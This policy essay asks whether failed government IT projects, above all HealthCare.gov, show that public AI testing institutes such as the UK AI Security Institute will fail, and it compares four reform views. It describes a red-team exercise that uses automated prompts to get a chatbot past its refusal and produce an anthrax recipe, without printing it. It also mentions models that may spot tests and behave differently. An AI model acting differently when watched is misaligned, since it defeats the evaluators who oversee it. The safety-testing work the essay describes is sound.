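# What government IT procurement failures imply for building public AI evaluation institutions

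## Public AI testing institutes and the argument from failed IT projects

A testing institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The UK opened the first in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The United States, Japan, Singapore, India, Canada and several other countries have since formed their own institutes, and the European Union does related work through a regulator, the EU AI Office. These bodies mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of private companies build these models.

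Such an institute depends on the state doing a hard technical job well, and the state's record with technical jobs is discouraging. HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, broke down at its launch in 2013. The NHS National Programme for IT, a plan to computerise patient records across England, ran for most of a decade before ministers dismantled it. Critics of public testing expect an AI institute to fail as these projects did. Some supporters conclude from the same two cases that governments should employ far more technical people, including testers. Judging between these views requires knowing what the testers do and how a government buys software.

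### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what it does when someone tries to bypass its safeguards. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) is a New York Times reporter's account of watching AISI staff run an evaluation in London in spring 2026. Four testers tested whether they could get a chatbot to produce instructions for making anthrax as a weapon.

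Testers need a developer's agreement to test a model kept on the developer's own servers, but not one whose files the developer has published for anyone to download. According to the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) own profile, leading companies give it access to models before release. The UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*, a minister's letter to Parliament, instructs the institute to test both kinds of model, from any country. It is less clear how much the testers can learn about the companies' internal work. AISI claims in its profile to have privileged access to the companies' "development approaches", but The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety work but keep their training methods to themselves.

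Next, the designers of the test have to turn a worry ("could this help a terrorist?") into a question whose answer can be scored. The anthrax exercise tested safeguards by measuring how much effort it takes to get forbidden material out of a model. A test of ability needs a different design. For cyberattacks, AISI uses a simulated break-in to a company network. The break-in has 32 steps and would take a skilled human about 20 hours, so testers can record how far a model gets. For both kinds of test, the designers have to decide in advance what counts as success, how many attempts to allow and how much computing power to use.

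The four testers first asked the chatbot plainly for a list of ingredients, and it refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, until one reply contained a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Most of the labour in a test like this goes into writing software, which the testers do themselves. AISI gives away much of its testing software, including a package called Inspect, so that outside researchers can run similar tests.

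Before a page of alarming text counts as a finding, somebody with the right scientific training has to judge whether the recipe would work and whether it adds anything to what a determined person could find in a library. Negative results are even harder to interpret, since a model that resists a week of attacks may give way in the second week. AISI made a similar point about cyber tests in a July 2026 briefing, summarised in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). It said that a result means little unless the computing budget is known, because tests with small computing budgets can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI also studies whether models recognise a test and behave differently during it, which would make any result, good or bad, less trustworthy.

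Finally, the testers report their findings, telling the developer first about any holes in its safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads the team that simulates attacks, told the reporter that companies try to fix the problem and then come back to the institute with what they have done. The government learns about AISI's work in several ways. AISI shares some research only with certain agencies and companies and publishes the rest, sometimes quickly. It published its findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, six days after the company announced the model. The institute's leaders also sometimes raise concerns that go beyond a single test. In November 2026, AISI's two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), who quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee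 the next day. In the quoted passage, the directors said that AI abilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though they said they were highly uncertain (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

At no point in this sequence can AISI's testers forbid a release. Whether anyone can depends on which institute is doing the testing.

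### Three institutes in late 2026

**AISI** belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the summer of 2026. The new government broke up that department on 22 July, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The footer of AISI's website still named the old department at the end of November, but it was almost certainly out of date, because the Cabinet Office had announced a senior appointment at the institute in September (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

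The institute has no regulatory power. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers planned to add "binding regulatory functions" to its advisory role (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), and seven months later The Star still described it as having none. Its influence depends on its expertise and on companies' willingness to cooperate. Ministers do want it to help shape international technical standards, as the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an October speech (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). Narayan said it had over a hundred technical experts. The Star's figure of roughly 100 employees in total is probably a little low, because the institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams.

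**CAISSI**, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the American counterpart, a division of the Commerce Department that has had three names since 2023. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the division "tiny" and puts its allocation at $10 million a year. CAISSI also relies on companies' consent. Leading companies volunteered to share details of their models with it under the Biden administration, and the Trump administration's safety pact of September 2026 is also voluntary. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders have little to judge it by. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften the findings, while others think that being closer to the president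 might bring CAISSI more money.

The **EU AI Office** is part of the European Commission and is the only one of the three with legal power to enforce its requests. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do it, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's sale in Europe or order its withdrawal. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026. It counted more than 125 staff in the Office in 2025, but that number includes lawyers, economists and policy officials, so it is not directly comparable to AISI's hundred technical experts. The Office also has no budget of its own to compare with the other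 two, because it is not a separate agency and its costs are part of the Commission's spending.

The British and American budgets can be compared with some care. The New York Times report in The Star compares £360 million of British government money, about $480 million, with the $10 million that the American centre receives each year. Taken at face value, those figures make the British institute 48 times richer, but the AP puts the ratio at eight to one.

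The AP's eight-to-one ratio is the one to use, because the New York Times's £360 million cannot be an annual sum. AISI's profile lists its funding as £66 million per financial year. The government's 2025 spending plans imply nearly the same amount. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports £240 million for the institute out of a £2 billion AI programme. According to Highways Magazine, that programme runs for four years, from 2026-27 to 2029-30, so the institute would get £60 million a year. The AP's ratio gives a similar figure, since eight times CAISSI's $10 million is $80 million, or about £60 million at the autumn 2026 exchange rate. The New York Times gives no period for its £360 million, but the figure would fit a total from the institute's founding to 2030, with £240 million for the four years ahead and £120 million for the years before.

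That last £120 million is separate from the £120 million that the government promised in October 2026, five months after the New York Times report. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the October money as additional funding for testing, research and technical standards, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts it to $161 million. The Treasury did not say how many years it covers. If it were spread over the three financial years from 2027 to 2030, it would raise AISI's funding to about £100 million a year, some 13 times CAISSI's allocation. AISI also has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers worth more than £1.5 billion. Other researchers use them too, so their value does not belong in the institute's budget, but the access saves the institute a large expense.

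### How a government buys a large IT system

Procurement is the set of rules and steps a public body follows to buy goods and services. Suppose a ministry wants a system to pay a benefit to two million people. Its officials first write a specification, an often very long document that lists everything the system must do. They then put the work out to tender, which means inviting companies to bid and scoring the bids against criteria published in advance, so that a losing bidder can check that the contest was fair and go to court if it was not. The winner signs a contract that fixes the price, the deadlines and the procedure for changes. At acceptance, months or years later, officials compare the delivered system with the specification and either pay for it or send it back.

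Each stage is a sensible guard against waste and favouritism, but each can go wrong. Officials write the specification when they know least about the system. When the law on the benefit changes halfway through, the ministry has to renegotiate with a supplier that no longer has competitors. If five companies build five parts, a systems integrator has to be responsible for making the parts work together. Otherwise, all five can fulfil their contracts and the system can still fail. Acceptance protects the public only if someone on the government's side can recognise a bad system before two million people try to use it.

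Arguments about government technology often use the terms "in-house capacity" and "intelligent customer". In-house capacity means skilled state employees who can do the technical work themselves. An intelligent customer is a buyer with enough expertise to specify, judge and, if necessary, reject what a supplier delivers. A ministry can be an intelligent customer without building anything, if it employs even a few engineers who can read the supplier's code and recognise when it is likely to fail soon after launch. It is less clear how long those engineers would keep their skills if they only inspected other people's work.

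### The argument in three steps

With these terms in hand, the case against public testing institutes can be put briefly:

1. States often fail at technology.
2. Building a testing institute is a task of the same kind.
3. So a testing institute will probably fail.

This argument estimates the new institute's chance of failure from the failure rate in a reference class, a set of past cases used to judge a new one. If, hypothetically, six in ten large government IT projects failed and we knew nothing else about the institute, we would put its chance of failing at about 60%. A different reference class would give a different estimate. Narayan's speech, for instance, compared the present moment to 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills, and did not mention IT projects.

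Hardly anyone denies that HealthCare.gov and the NHS programme went wrong, but people disagree about whether they show that states often fail at technology. They disagree about what counts as a failure, since engineers repaired HealthCare.gov within months while ministers abandoned the NHS programme, and even more about the cause. The cause determines how far these cases apply to a public AI testing institute. If the projects failed because officials bought expertise they should have employed, they are weak evidence against an institute that employs its own testers. But if they failed because of hiring and purchasing rules that bind every public body, the institute would have the same problem.

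Three further disputes therefore bear on the claim that building an institute is the same kind of task as an IT project. The first is whether testing a model resembles delivering an IT system at all. The other two are whether governments can hire and keep people able to test frontier models, and whether purchasing rules slow the testing down. These two matter because the old causes of failure would reach a new institute through hiring and purchasing.

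A public AI testing institute might avoid every problem that ruined the IT projects and still fail, because it depends on the companies it is supposed to check or because a new government dismantles it. The prediction of failure would then be correct, but not for the reasons the argument gives. A high chance of failure is also a reason to prefer private testers only if they would do better.

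## Four views of what the IT record implies

The dispute over who should test AI has four main sides. Some people would have the state license private organisations to do the testing. Others would have the state employ its own testers. A third group would first change the state's hiring and procurement rules. The arguments of a fourth group suggest setting the IT projects aside, because a testing institute has closer precedents elsewhere.

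Hardly anyone has used failed government IT projects to argue for a plan for testing AI. Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, has written at length about why government software fails, but she leaves AI safety to others. People who propose plans for AI testing mostly base them on other reasons, such as incentives, pay or recent court decisions. Each view therefore depends on a link between government software failures and AI testing that its holders did not supply, and some of those links are weaker than others.

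### Private testers under public licence

On the private-testing view, the state should license or accredit private testers because it would do the testing badly itself. The most developed version is the "regulatory market" proposed by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. They called public sector solutions "inevitably limited" in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield 2020) and worked out their alternative in detail in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark 2023).

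A regulatory market has three parties. The government decides what result it wants, such as a ceiling on the accident rate of self-driving cars. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, devise ways to achieve that result and apply for a licence. Regulated businesses must then buy the services of a licensed regulator, though they can choose which one and can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they cannot compete by being lenient, because the government audits their results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

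Hadfield and Clark apply the scheme to the danger that a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every developer of such a model must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would decide which companies deserved a licence. At first they would apply a general principle that a company's work should justify high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins, even when attackers used the best available methods on it. The experts would decide what counted as "high confidence" and make the principle more specific as they learned.

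The case for this arrangement rests on three premises:

1. Methods of testing have to improve about as fast as the models do.
2. Only a market will attract enough money and talent to make that happen.
3. A government can set the goal, and check whether private testers reach it, without inventing the methods itself.

In support of the second premise, Clark and Hadfield pointed out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion. They doubt better recruitment would close the gap. They argue that even top engineers who took government jobs would lack the incentives and support to invent new regulatory technology, which is "just not what the public sector is good at". A private regulator could also hold licences in many countries, so a small state could benefit from methods it could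 never have paid for. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds on their work, adds that AI agents will let small teams do far more regulatory work, and that competition among private bodies is the best way to discover how.

Hadfield and Clark base all this on incentives. Failed IT projects would be awkward to add as further evidence that public bodies handle technology badly. Private contractors built HealthCare.gov under government supervision, for example, so its failure seems to raise as much doubt about a government's ability to supervise private firms as about its ability to do technical work.

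Supporters of public testers reject the third premise. They doubt that a government unable to test a model could tell a careful testing company from a careless one. The problem is worse for AI catastrophes than for car accidents, because officials can count crashes to see which private regulator's customers have too many, but they cannot wait for biological attacks to learn which testing company was careless. Whoever grants the licences therefore has to judge the quality of the tests.

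Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger and give two examples. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies rated risky investments without formal government oversight and were legally protected from liability for their mistakes. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems and had far too little money to oversee the work. Hadfield and Clark conclude that a regulatory market would also fail if the government did not pay for strong oversight.

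They also write that a competitive market of regulators will be difficult to sustain if only two or three companies build a type of AI. Frontier AI may be such a case. The scheme is attractive partly because officials could watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, but with so few frontier developers, officials might have about as many regulators to watch as companies.

### The 2026 proposals for private testing

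The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create something close to a regulatory market. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would establish independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to audit AI developers. Fathom, which advocates independent verification, praises the bill for letting rival verifiers improve their methods while the government keeps the power to revoke their licences. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards into law.

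The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a system in which a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license verifiers. Any frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed verifier and show it unredacted records at any time. The verifier would assess whether the developer's safety plans, governance, monitoring and precautions were adequate. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model by emergency order. These audits would be broader than AISI's evaluations because they would cover the company as well as the model.

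Each developer would hire its own verifier, and so would presumably pay it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes several protections against this conflict of interest. The Under Secretary would have to write rules about verifiers' funding and could license only applicants that had shown they were independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent.

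The bill's standard is hard to apply. It counts precautions as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so somebody has to weigh, say, faster medical research against a small chance of mass death. Hadfield and Clark object to leaving such choices to private bodies that aren't accountable to voters. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements under the bill, but the verifiers would still do much of the weighing.

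Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants one body instead of a market. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he called for an organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator of the US brokerage industry. FINRA is a nonprofit (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). The firms it regulates pay for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

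Under the Hassabis plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Industry would provide most of the money so that the testing body could afford excellent staff and large amounts of computing power. The body would first consult developers on its tests, and later write secret tests that developers could not train their models to pass. Hassabis wanted most of the board to be independent of the industry and hoped the body would be working by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

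The government failure Hassabis had in mind involved export controls, not IT. He told Axios that the Trump administration's recent treatment of Anthropic had been "a bit of a wake-up call". An export-control order had frozen the company's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. A FINRA-style body would supply that procedure. But it would have no rivals, so it would lack the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to improve testing methods. It would also get most of its money from the companies whose models it judged.

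The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) focuses on who chooses the tester. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote it, object that AI companies pick the vendors that now provide outside assessments. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, fund them through voluntary fees from companies, and assign an auditor to each audit so that developers could not shop around for a lenient one.

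Garcia and Siegel Singh give a legal reason for using private auditors. They think independent federal agencies could have done the work directly, but argue that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened those agencies' expertise and independence. Someone who thinks public bodies are bad at technology can therefore support the clearinghouse, but cannot cite its designers for that view.

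The plans differ most in how they pay for testers and choose them:

| Plan | Who oversees the testers | Who pays them | Who chooses the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Each government that licenses them | Developers | Each developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | Developers, presumably | Each developer |
| FINRA-style body | US federal government | Mostly industry | Nobody, as there is only one |
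| Evaluation clearinghouse | Federal clearinghouse | Industry, through opt-in fees | The clearinghouse |

Two of the people behind these plans work for companies that the testers would examine. That does not make their arguments wrong, and Clark has also argued for public testing.

### Testers on the public payroll

On the in-house view, the state failed at IT because it bought expertise it should have employed, and it would repeat the mistake by buying its AI tests. Pahlka (2024) made the argument about IT to a Senate committee in *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*, saying that leaders of both parties had mistaken the digital revolution for a change of tools. Because they saw software as a tool to buy, they wrote elaborate rules for buying it and did not hire enough people who understood it.

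She illustrated this with the experience of Jez Humble, an engineer at 18F, a federal software team. Humble wanted to buy cloud computing, which charges customers for the computing they use. The contracting officer needed to know the amount in advance. After more than two hours, the officer explained that when the government orders 100 sandbags, it gets 100 sandbags. Humble eventually got the services, but on worse terms and after far more work than a private company would have faced.

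Pahlka contrasts two ways of paying for software. Under the "project" model, officials specify, tender and accept a system once, then cut the team to a minimum. The system ages until somebody has to find money to replace it. Under the "product" model, a small core team stays in place, directs any contractors and keeps improving the software. She thinks the second model costs less in the long run and produces software that works.

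Evaluations need the same continuous attention. Hassabis expects to update his tests about every quarter, so a contract for a fixed set of tests would soon be worth very little. Pahlka also lists heavy reliance on independent verification and validation (IV&V), in which an outside party checks a supplier's work, among the features of the project model. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have a different job, but they too would be outside checkers, which should worry anyone who expects such checkers to make up for a lack of skill inside government.

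Her diagnosis is more hopeful than it first appears. She observes that government mastered procurement, which is as specialised and mysterious to outsiders as the inner workings of an AI model. On this account, the state can build technical skill but chose the wrong subject. That contradicts Hadfield and Clark's claim that public bodies are badly suited to inventing regulatory technology, although running a good website is a different achievement from inventing new tests.

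Pahlka did not extend the argument to testing institutes. She told the senators that AI safety experts were better placed than she was to discuss constraints on AI. Others have made the case for public measurement of AI. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments continuously measure what AI systems can do and how people use them. They gave three reasons for building much of this capacity in-house. Officials would get measurements suited to their decisions. The work would train public employees who could then advise other departments. And the government could reuse its data and tools for new purposes, with less dependence on outsiders.

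Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would probably fund measurement schemes that served their own commercial interests. They expected governments to examine products that any customer could buy, and did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal information. AISI already goes beyond that by testing unreleased models.

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded AISI, gave a simpler reason for it in a speech in October 2023, shortly before the institute opened. He said that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety, and that the country should not rely on them to mark their own homework. This is a good argument against leaving the tests to developers, but it does not show that the tester has to be a public employee, because a private tester with secure funding could also be independent. The institute's founding document comes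 closer to showing that, in a passage Hadfield and Clark quote, which gives governments a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations".

The in-house argument is that government software failed for lack of skilled staff, that AI testing needs such staff even more because the tests go out of date so quickly, and that the state should therefore employ them. Its critics mostly dispute the assumption that a government can recruit these people and let them work. Pahlka is optimistic about the supply of candidates. She says that many technologists want to serve, and that organisations that place them in government have a backlog. But those candidates can wait nine months or longer to start.

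### Changing the rules first

The long wait is a symptom of what most concerns supporters of the reform-first view. They think general hiring and purchasing rules must change before testing institutes can succeed, because special exemptions do not last. Pahlka also holds this view. She writes that a government can increase its capacity by employing more of the right people and by putting fewer burdens on them. Her book *Recoding America* (2023) is largely about the burdens.

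According to Pahlka, lawmakers and agencies keep adding rules and almost never remove any. When she worked on California's unemployment insurance during the pandemic, she found nearly 10,000 pages of regulations. One claims processor who had been there for 17 years kept calling himself "the new guy" because he was still learning the job. Skilled recruits cannot fix this by themselves. Humble had come from successful technology companies, but she says he spent most of his time in government on bureaucratic battles. Agencies cannot cancel most of the rules because many come from statute, so Pahlka asks Congress for a "spring cleaning".

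This part of the reform-first view does come from the IT record. Applying it to AI testing also assumes that the same rules would bind a testing institute, which is plausible for an American one. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, published in March 2026, describes how the rules affect AI specialists in particular. Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood wrote it for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, and their complaints overlap a good deal with Pahlka's. Federal pay is capped at about $250,000 even for senior executives, while they estimate that the median software engineer in the AI industry earns more than $500,000. Recruits may have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Purchasing rules can delay a new AI tool or discourage its maker from dealing with the government at all.

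Salvador and colleagues agree with the reform-first diagnosis, but most of their hiring remedies are exemptions. They suggest that Congress let senior officials each hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal procedures and pay ranges. They also want more temporary appointments from universities and companies, and more jobs exempt from open competition. They note that agencies can already skip most of the usual steps when hiring AI specialists, under a permission that runs through 2028. A supporter of general reform could cite that expiry date as the weakness of relying on exemptions. Salvador and colleagues also worry about permanence, and they want Congress to write the American testing institute, then called CAISI, into law and protect its mission from political turnover.

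The reform-first and in-house views disagree about whether exemptions last. Neither Pahlka's case nor the America First paper depends on the claim that they don't. Pahlka wants to remove rules because they harm every agency, while Salvador and colleagues mainly want ways around them. Establishing the claim would require checking how many earlier technical teams in government kept their exemptions.

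People who would rather build institutes now can also argue from timing. Pahlka says the unemployment insurance rules have accumulated for close to 90 years. Clearing them away could take many years, and companies release new frontier models several times a year. Even a five-year exemption might cover the years that matter most. Supporters of reform can reply that an institute that loses its best people in year six will have taught the government little, and that every exemption makes general reform less urgent to officials who might otherwise demand it.

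### Laboratories and inspectorates as precedents

On the wrong-comparison view, a testing institute resembles a laboratory or an inspectorate more than an IT project, so the IT record is weak evidence about it. None of the people quoted so far makes this argument directly, so it has to be inferred from the precedents they use to explain what AI testing is.

Whittlestone and Clark's precedents include the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred face recognition systems from a range of companies. It found large differences in how well they worked for different demographic groups, and published 1,200 additional pages of technical analysis. An earlier NIST dataset and method had helped academics run *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of commercial systems that led IBM to improve its product. NIST's 2019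 testing is close to what AISI does, since public employees tested private companies' software and published what they found. CAISI, at first called the US AI Safety Institute, began inside NIST.

Others prefer inspectorates. Garcia and Siegel Singh open their case with independent crash tests for cars and the certification of aircraft. Axios reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration with the power to block unsafe models. Narayan's factory inspectors of 1833 are another example. These precedents involve a legal power that AISI and CAISI lack, so they fit the EU AI Office better.

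The argument depends on two premises. The first is that an institute mainly produces judgements about somebody else's technology, so it most resembles bodies that measure and inspect. The second, usually left unstated, is that such bodies have done better than government IT projects. The evidence for this is mixed. NIST's face recognition work is a success, but the aviation regulator's oversight of Boeing was a disaster.

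Some of the old precedents favour private testers. Hadfield and Clark note that a private body, the Franklin Institute, developed safety standards in 1836 for steamboat boilers, which used to explode. The US aviation regulator still accepts a private association's standard for aircraft software. They add that private engineers could settle such matters because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, whereas people disagree about what makes an AI system fair. This difference is smaller for the dangers that frontier testers study. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, although people disagree about how much risk to accept in exchange for a model's benefits.

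Critics of the wrong-comparison view reject its first premise, or at least say it settles little, because a public laboratory must also hire programmers and buy computing power under government rules.

### Private testers still need public experts

The four views are easier to combine as plans for action than as diagnoses. Clark helped write both the case for private regulators and the case for public monitoring. Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to subcontract some of the work, especially where it needed deeper technical expertise. Pahlka's product teams almost always use contractors, directed by a core team that is often but not always inside government. The body Hassabis proposes would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests related to national security.

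Hadfield and Clark make the most important concession when they write that a government that licenses private regulators will still need more technical experts of its own. Their scheme would make recruiting these experts less difficult, but not easy. Under their design, someone has to decide whether an applicant's tests would catch a dangerous model, and notice when those tests have gone out of date. The licensing body therefore has to be an intelligent customer, even though the developers buy the regulators' services.

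Two versions of the Obernolte–Trahan legislation show how easily a government could forget this. A discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have made CAISI responsible for licensing. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, CAISI would also have evaluated AI systems itself. The draft authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present allocation, plus fees from verifiers and large developers. It would also have let CAISI pay critical technical experts above the normal federal scale. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money, but the draft combined private verification with a well-funded public institute.

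The July bill kept the licensing and left out most of the rest. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the new Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. The bill authorises no budget for the office, gives it no special hiring powers and allows it very limited fees. Yet the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for developers' safety plans and for the verifiers, and would have to find every element of an applicant's plan adequate before granting any licence.

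Congress could fix this by adding money and hiring powers, and the bill does provide for panels of outside experts to advise on licences. Without such fixes, a new office with few specialists would have to judge the work of organisations full of them, much like a ministry without engineers deciding whether to accept a contractor's IT system. Private testing therefore still depends on whether governments can hire technical people. It would require fewer of them, but nobody has carefully estimated how many fewer.

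### The disputed points

The four views part on six points:

1. **What caused the IT failures.** The in-house view needs a shortage of skilled staff to be the main cause, while the reform-first view needs the shortage itself to be a product of hiring and purchasing rules.
2. **Whether a testing institute is like an IT project.** If it is not, the wrong-comparison view is right and the causes of the old failures matter much less.
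3. **Whether governments can hire and keep people who can test frontier models.** The in-house view depends on this completely, and the private-testing view depends on it for the staff who grant licences.
4. **Whether purchasing rules slow testing down.** An institute with excellent staff could still wait months for computing power or outside expertise.
5. **Whether testers can check companies they depend on.** Private testers may need the companies' fees as well as their cooperation.
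6. **Whether technical teams in government last.** The reform-first view predicts that exemptions and the teams built on them will not survive for long, and the in-house view needs at least some of them to do so.

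## HealthCare.gov: how it failed and how it was repaired

HealthCare.gov is a useful case for comparing explanations of government IT failure because it broke down and then recovered within a few months, with mostly the same contractors. The changes made in those months may have supplied what the project lacked.

The Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, required a marketplace in every state where people could compare and buy private insurance. States could build their own or leave the job to the federal government. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, was responsible for the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, which served 36 states when it opened on 1 October 2013. CMS is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose internal watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General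 (2017), wrote the fullest account of what went wrong. For its case study, the office interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors and searched about 2.5 million documents. *Healthcare.gov* (2014), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers the project's main contracts.

### What the site had to do in one visit

A visitor first created an account, and the Enterprise Identity Management (EIDM) system checked their identity. The visitor then filled in an application with their income and household details. The core marketplace software, which the company CGI Federal was building, sent those details through a "data hub" to other agencies' databases. The Social Security Administration confirmed the visitor's Social Security number, the Department of Homeland Security checked citizenship or immigration status, and the tax authorities helped check income. The hub also checked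 whether the visitor already had coverage through a public programme, such as the one for military families, which would rule out a subsidy. The software needed the results of these checks before it could work out what help the visitor qualified for, show the available plans and send the visitor's choice to an insurer.

Visitors had to complete the first step to reach the later ones, and it failed. CMS had ordered EIDM as a login system for several of its programmes, including Medicare. QSSI, the company that built it, told the HHS Office of Inspector General that it had not known every visitor to HealthCare.gov would have to use it. QSSI had expected many people to browse plans with an "anonymous shopper" tool, which CMS postponed 11 days before the launch. The tool would not have helped, because CMS had designed it to require an account too.

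About 250,000 people used the site at once on the first day, five times as many as CMS had expected. Outages began within two hours, and only six people managed to apply and choose a plan that day. The US chief technology officer publicly blamed the number of visitors, which was partly right, since even after two months of repairs the site could hold only about 35,000 simultaneous users without crashing. But the software also wasted much of the site's capacity. Some operations that needed one or two database requests made more than a hundred, and each reply contained about ten times as much data as it should have. Engineers could not see the extent of these faults at first because they, like users, had to log in through EIDM.

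### Late decisions and a date that did not move

CMS hired CGI in September 2011 without knowing how many states the site would serve. Some HHS officials had predicted as few as eight. CMS learned only around January 2013 that there would be at least 34, which left nine months to prepare. It had also not finished writing the regulations that defined what a marketplace had to do. One contractor recalled that officials issued very few new regulations while they waited for the Supreme Court to rule on the law, which it did in June 2012.

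Programmers need to know such things precisely. For example, CMS decided late whether everyone in a family had to prove their identity or only one person, and each answer required different software. It also changed the design of the site's pages after CGI had worked on them for months. CGI was using agile development, in which a team builds software in short "sprints", often of two weeks, and the customer tries out each piece. This lets work start before every detail is settled, but CGI's managers said that CMS kept changing its instructions during the sprints, so pieces remained incomplete. The board that was supposed to approve changes often cancelled its meetings.

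The data hub, which generally worked at launch, suggests that earlier decisions would have helped a great deal. CMS ordered it in the same month as the core software, under the same type of contract and for the same deadline. But CMS officials told GAO that they had defined the hub's job more clearly and built a prototype before placing the order. The hub was also technically easier, so the comparison is imperfect, and its cost still rose from $30 million to nearly $85 million. However, the hub's contractor, QSSI, also built EIDM, which did not work, so the quality of the contractor cannot be the whole explanation.

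The launch date left no time to make up for late decisions. HHS had chosen 1 October to give people time to enrol, because the law required insurance coverage to begin by 1 January 2014. Some staff and contractors wrongly believed that the law also set the launch date. CMS's leaders never formally discussed a delay, although the agency had opened an earlier website, for Medicare's prescription drug programme, three weeks late. Some officials feared that a delay would encourage Congress to repeal the law, and CGI did not ask for one because the White House had publicly promised the date.

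CMS kept the launch date by shortening the checks and cutting features. It moved the final readiness review from March 2013 to September and postponed the Spanish-language site and the marketplace for small businesses.

### Sixty contracts and no systems integrator

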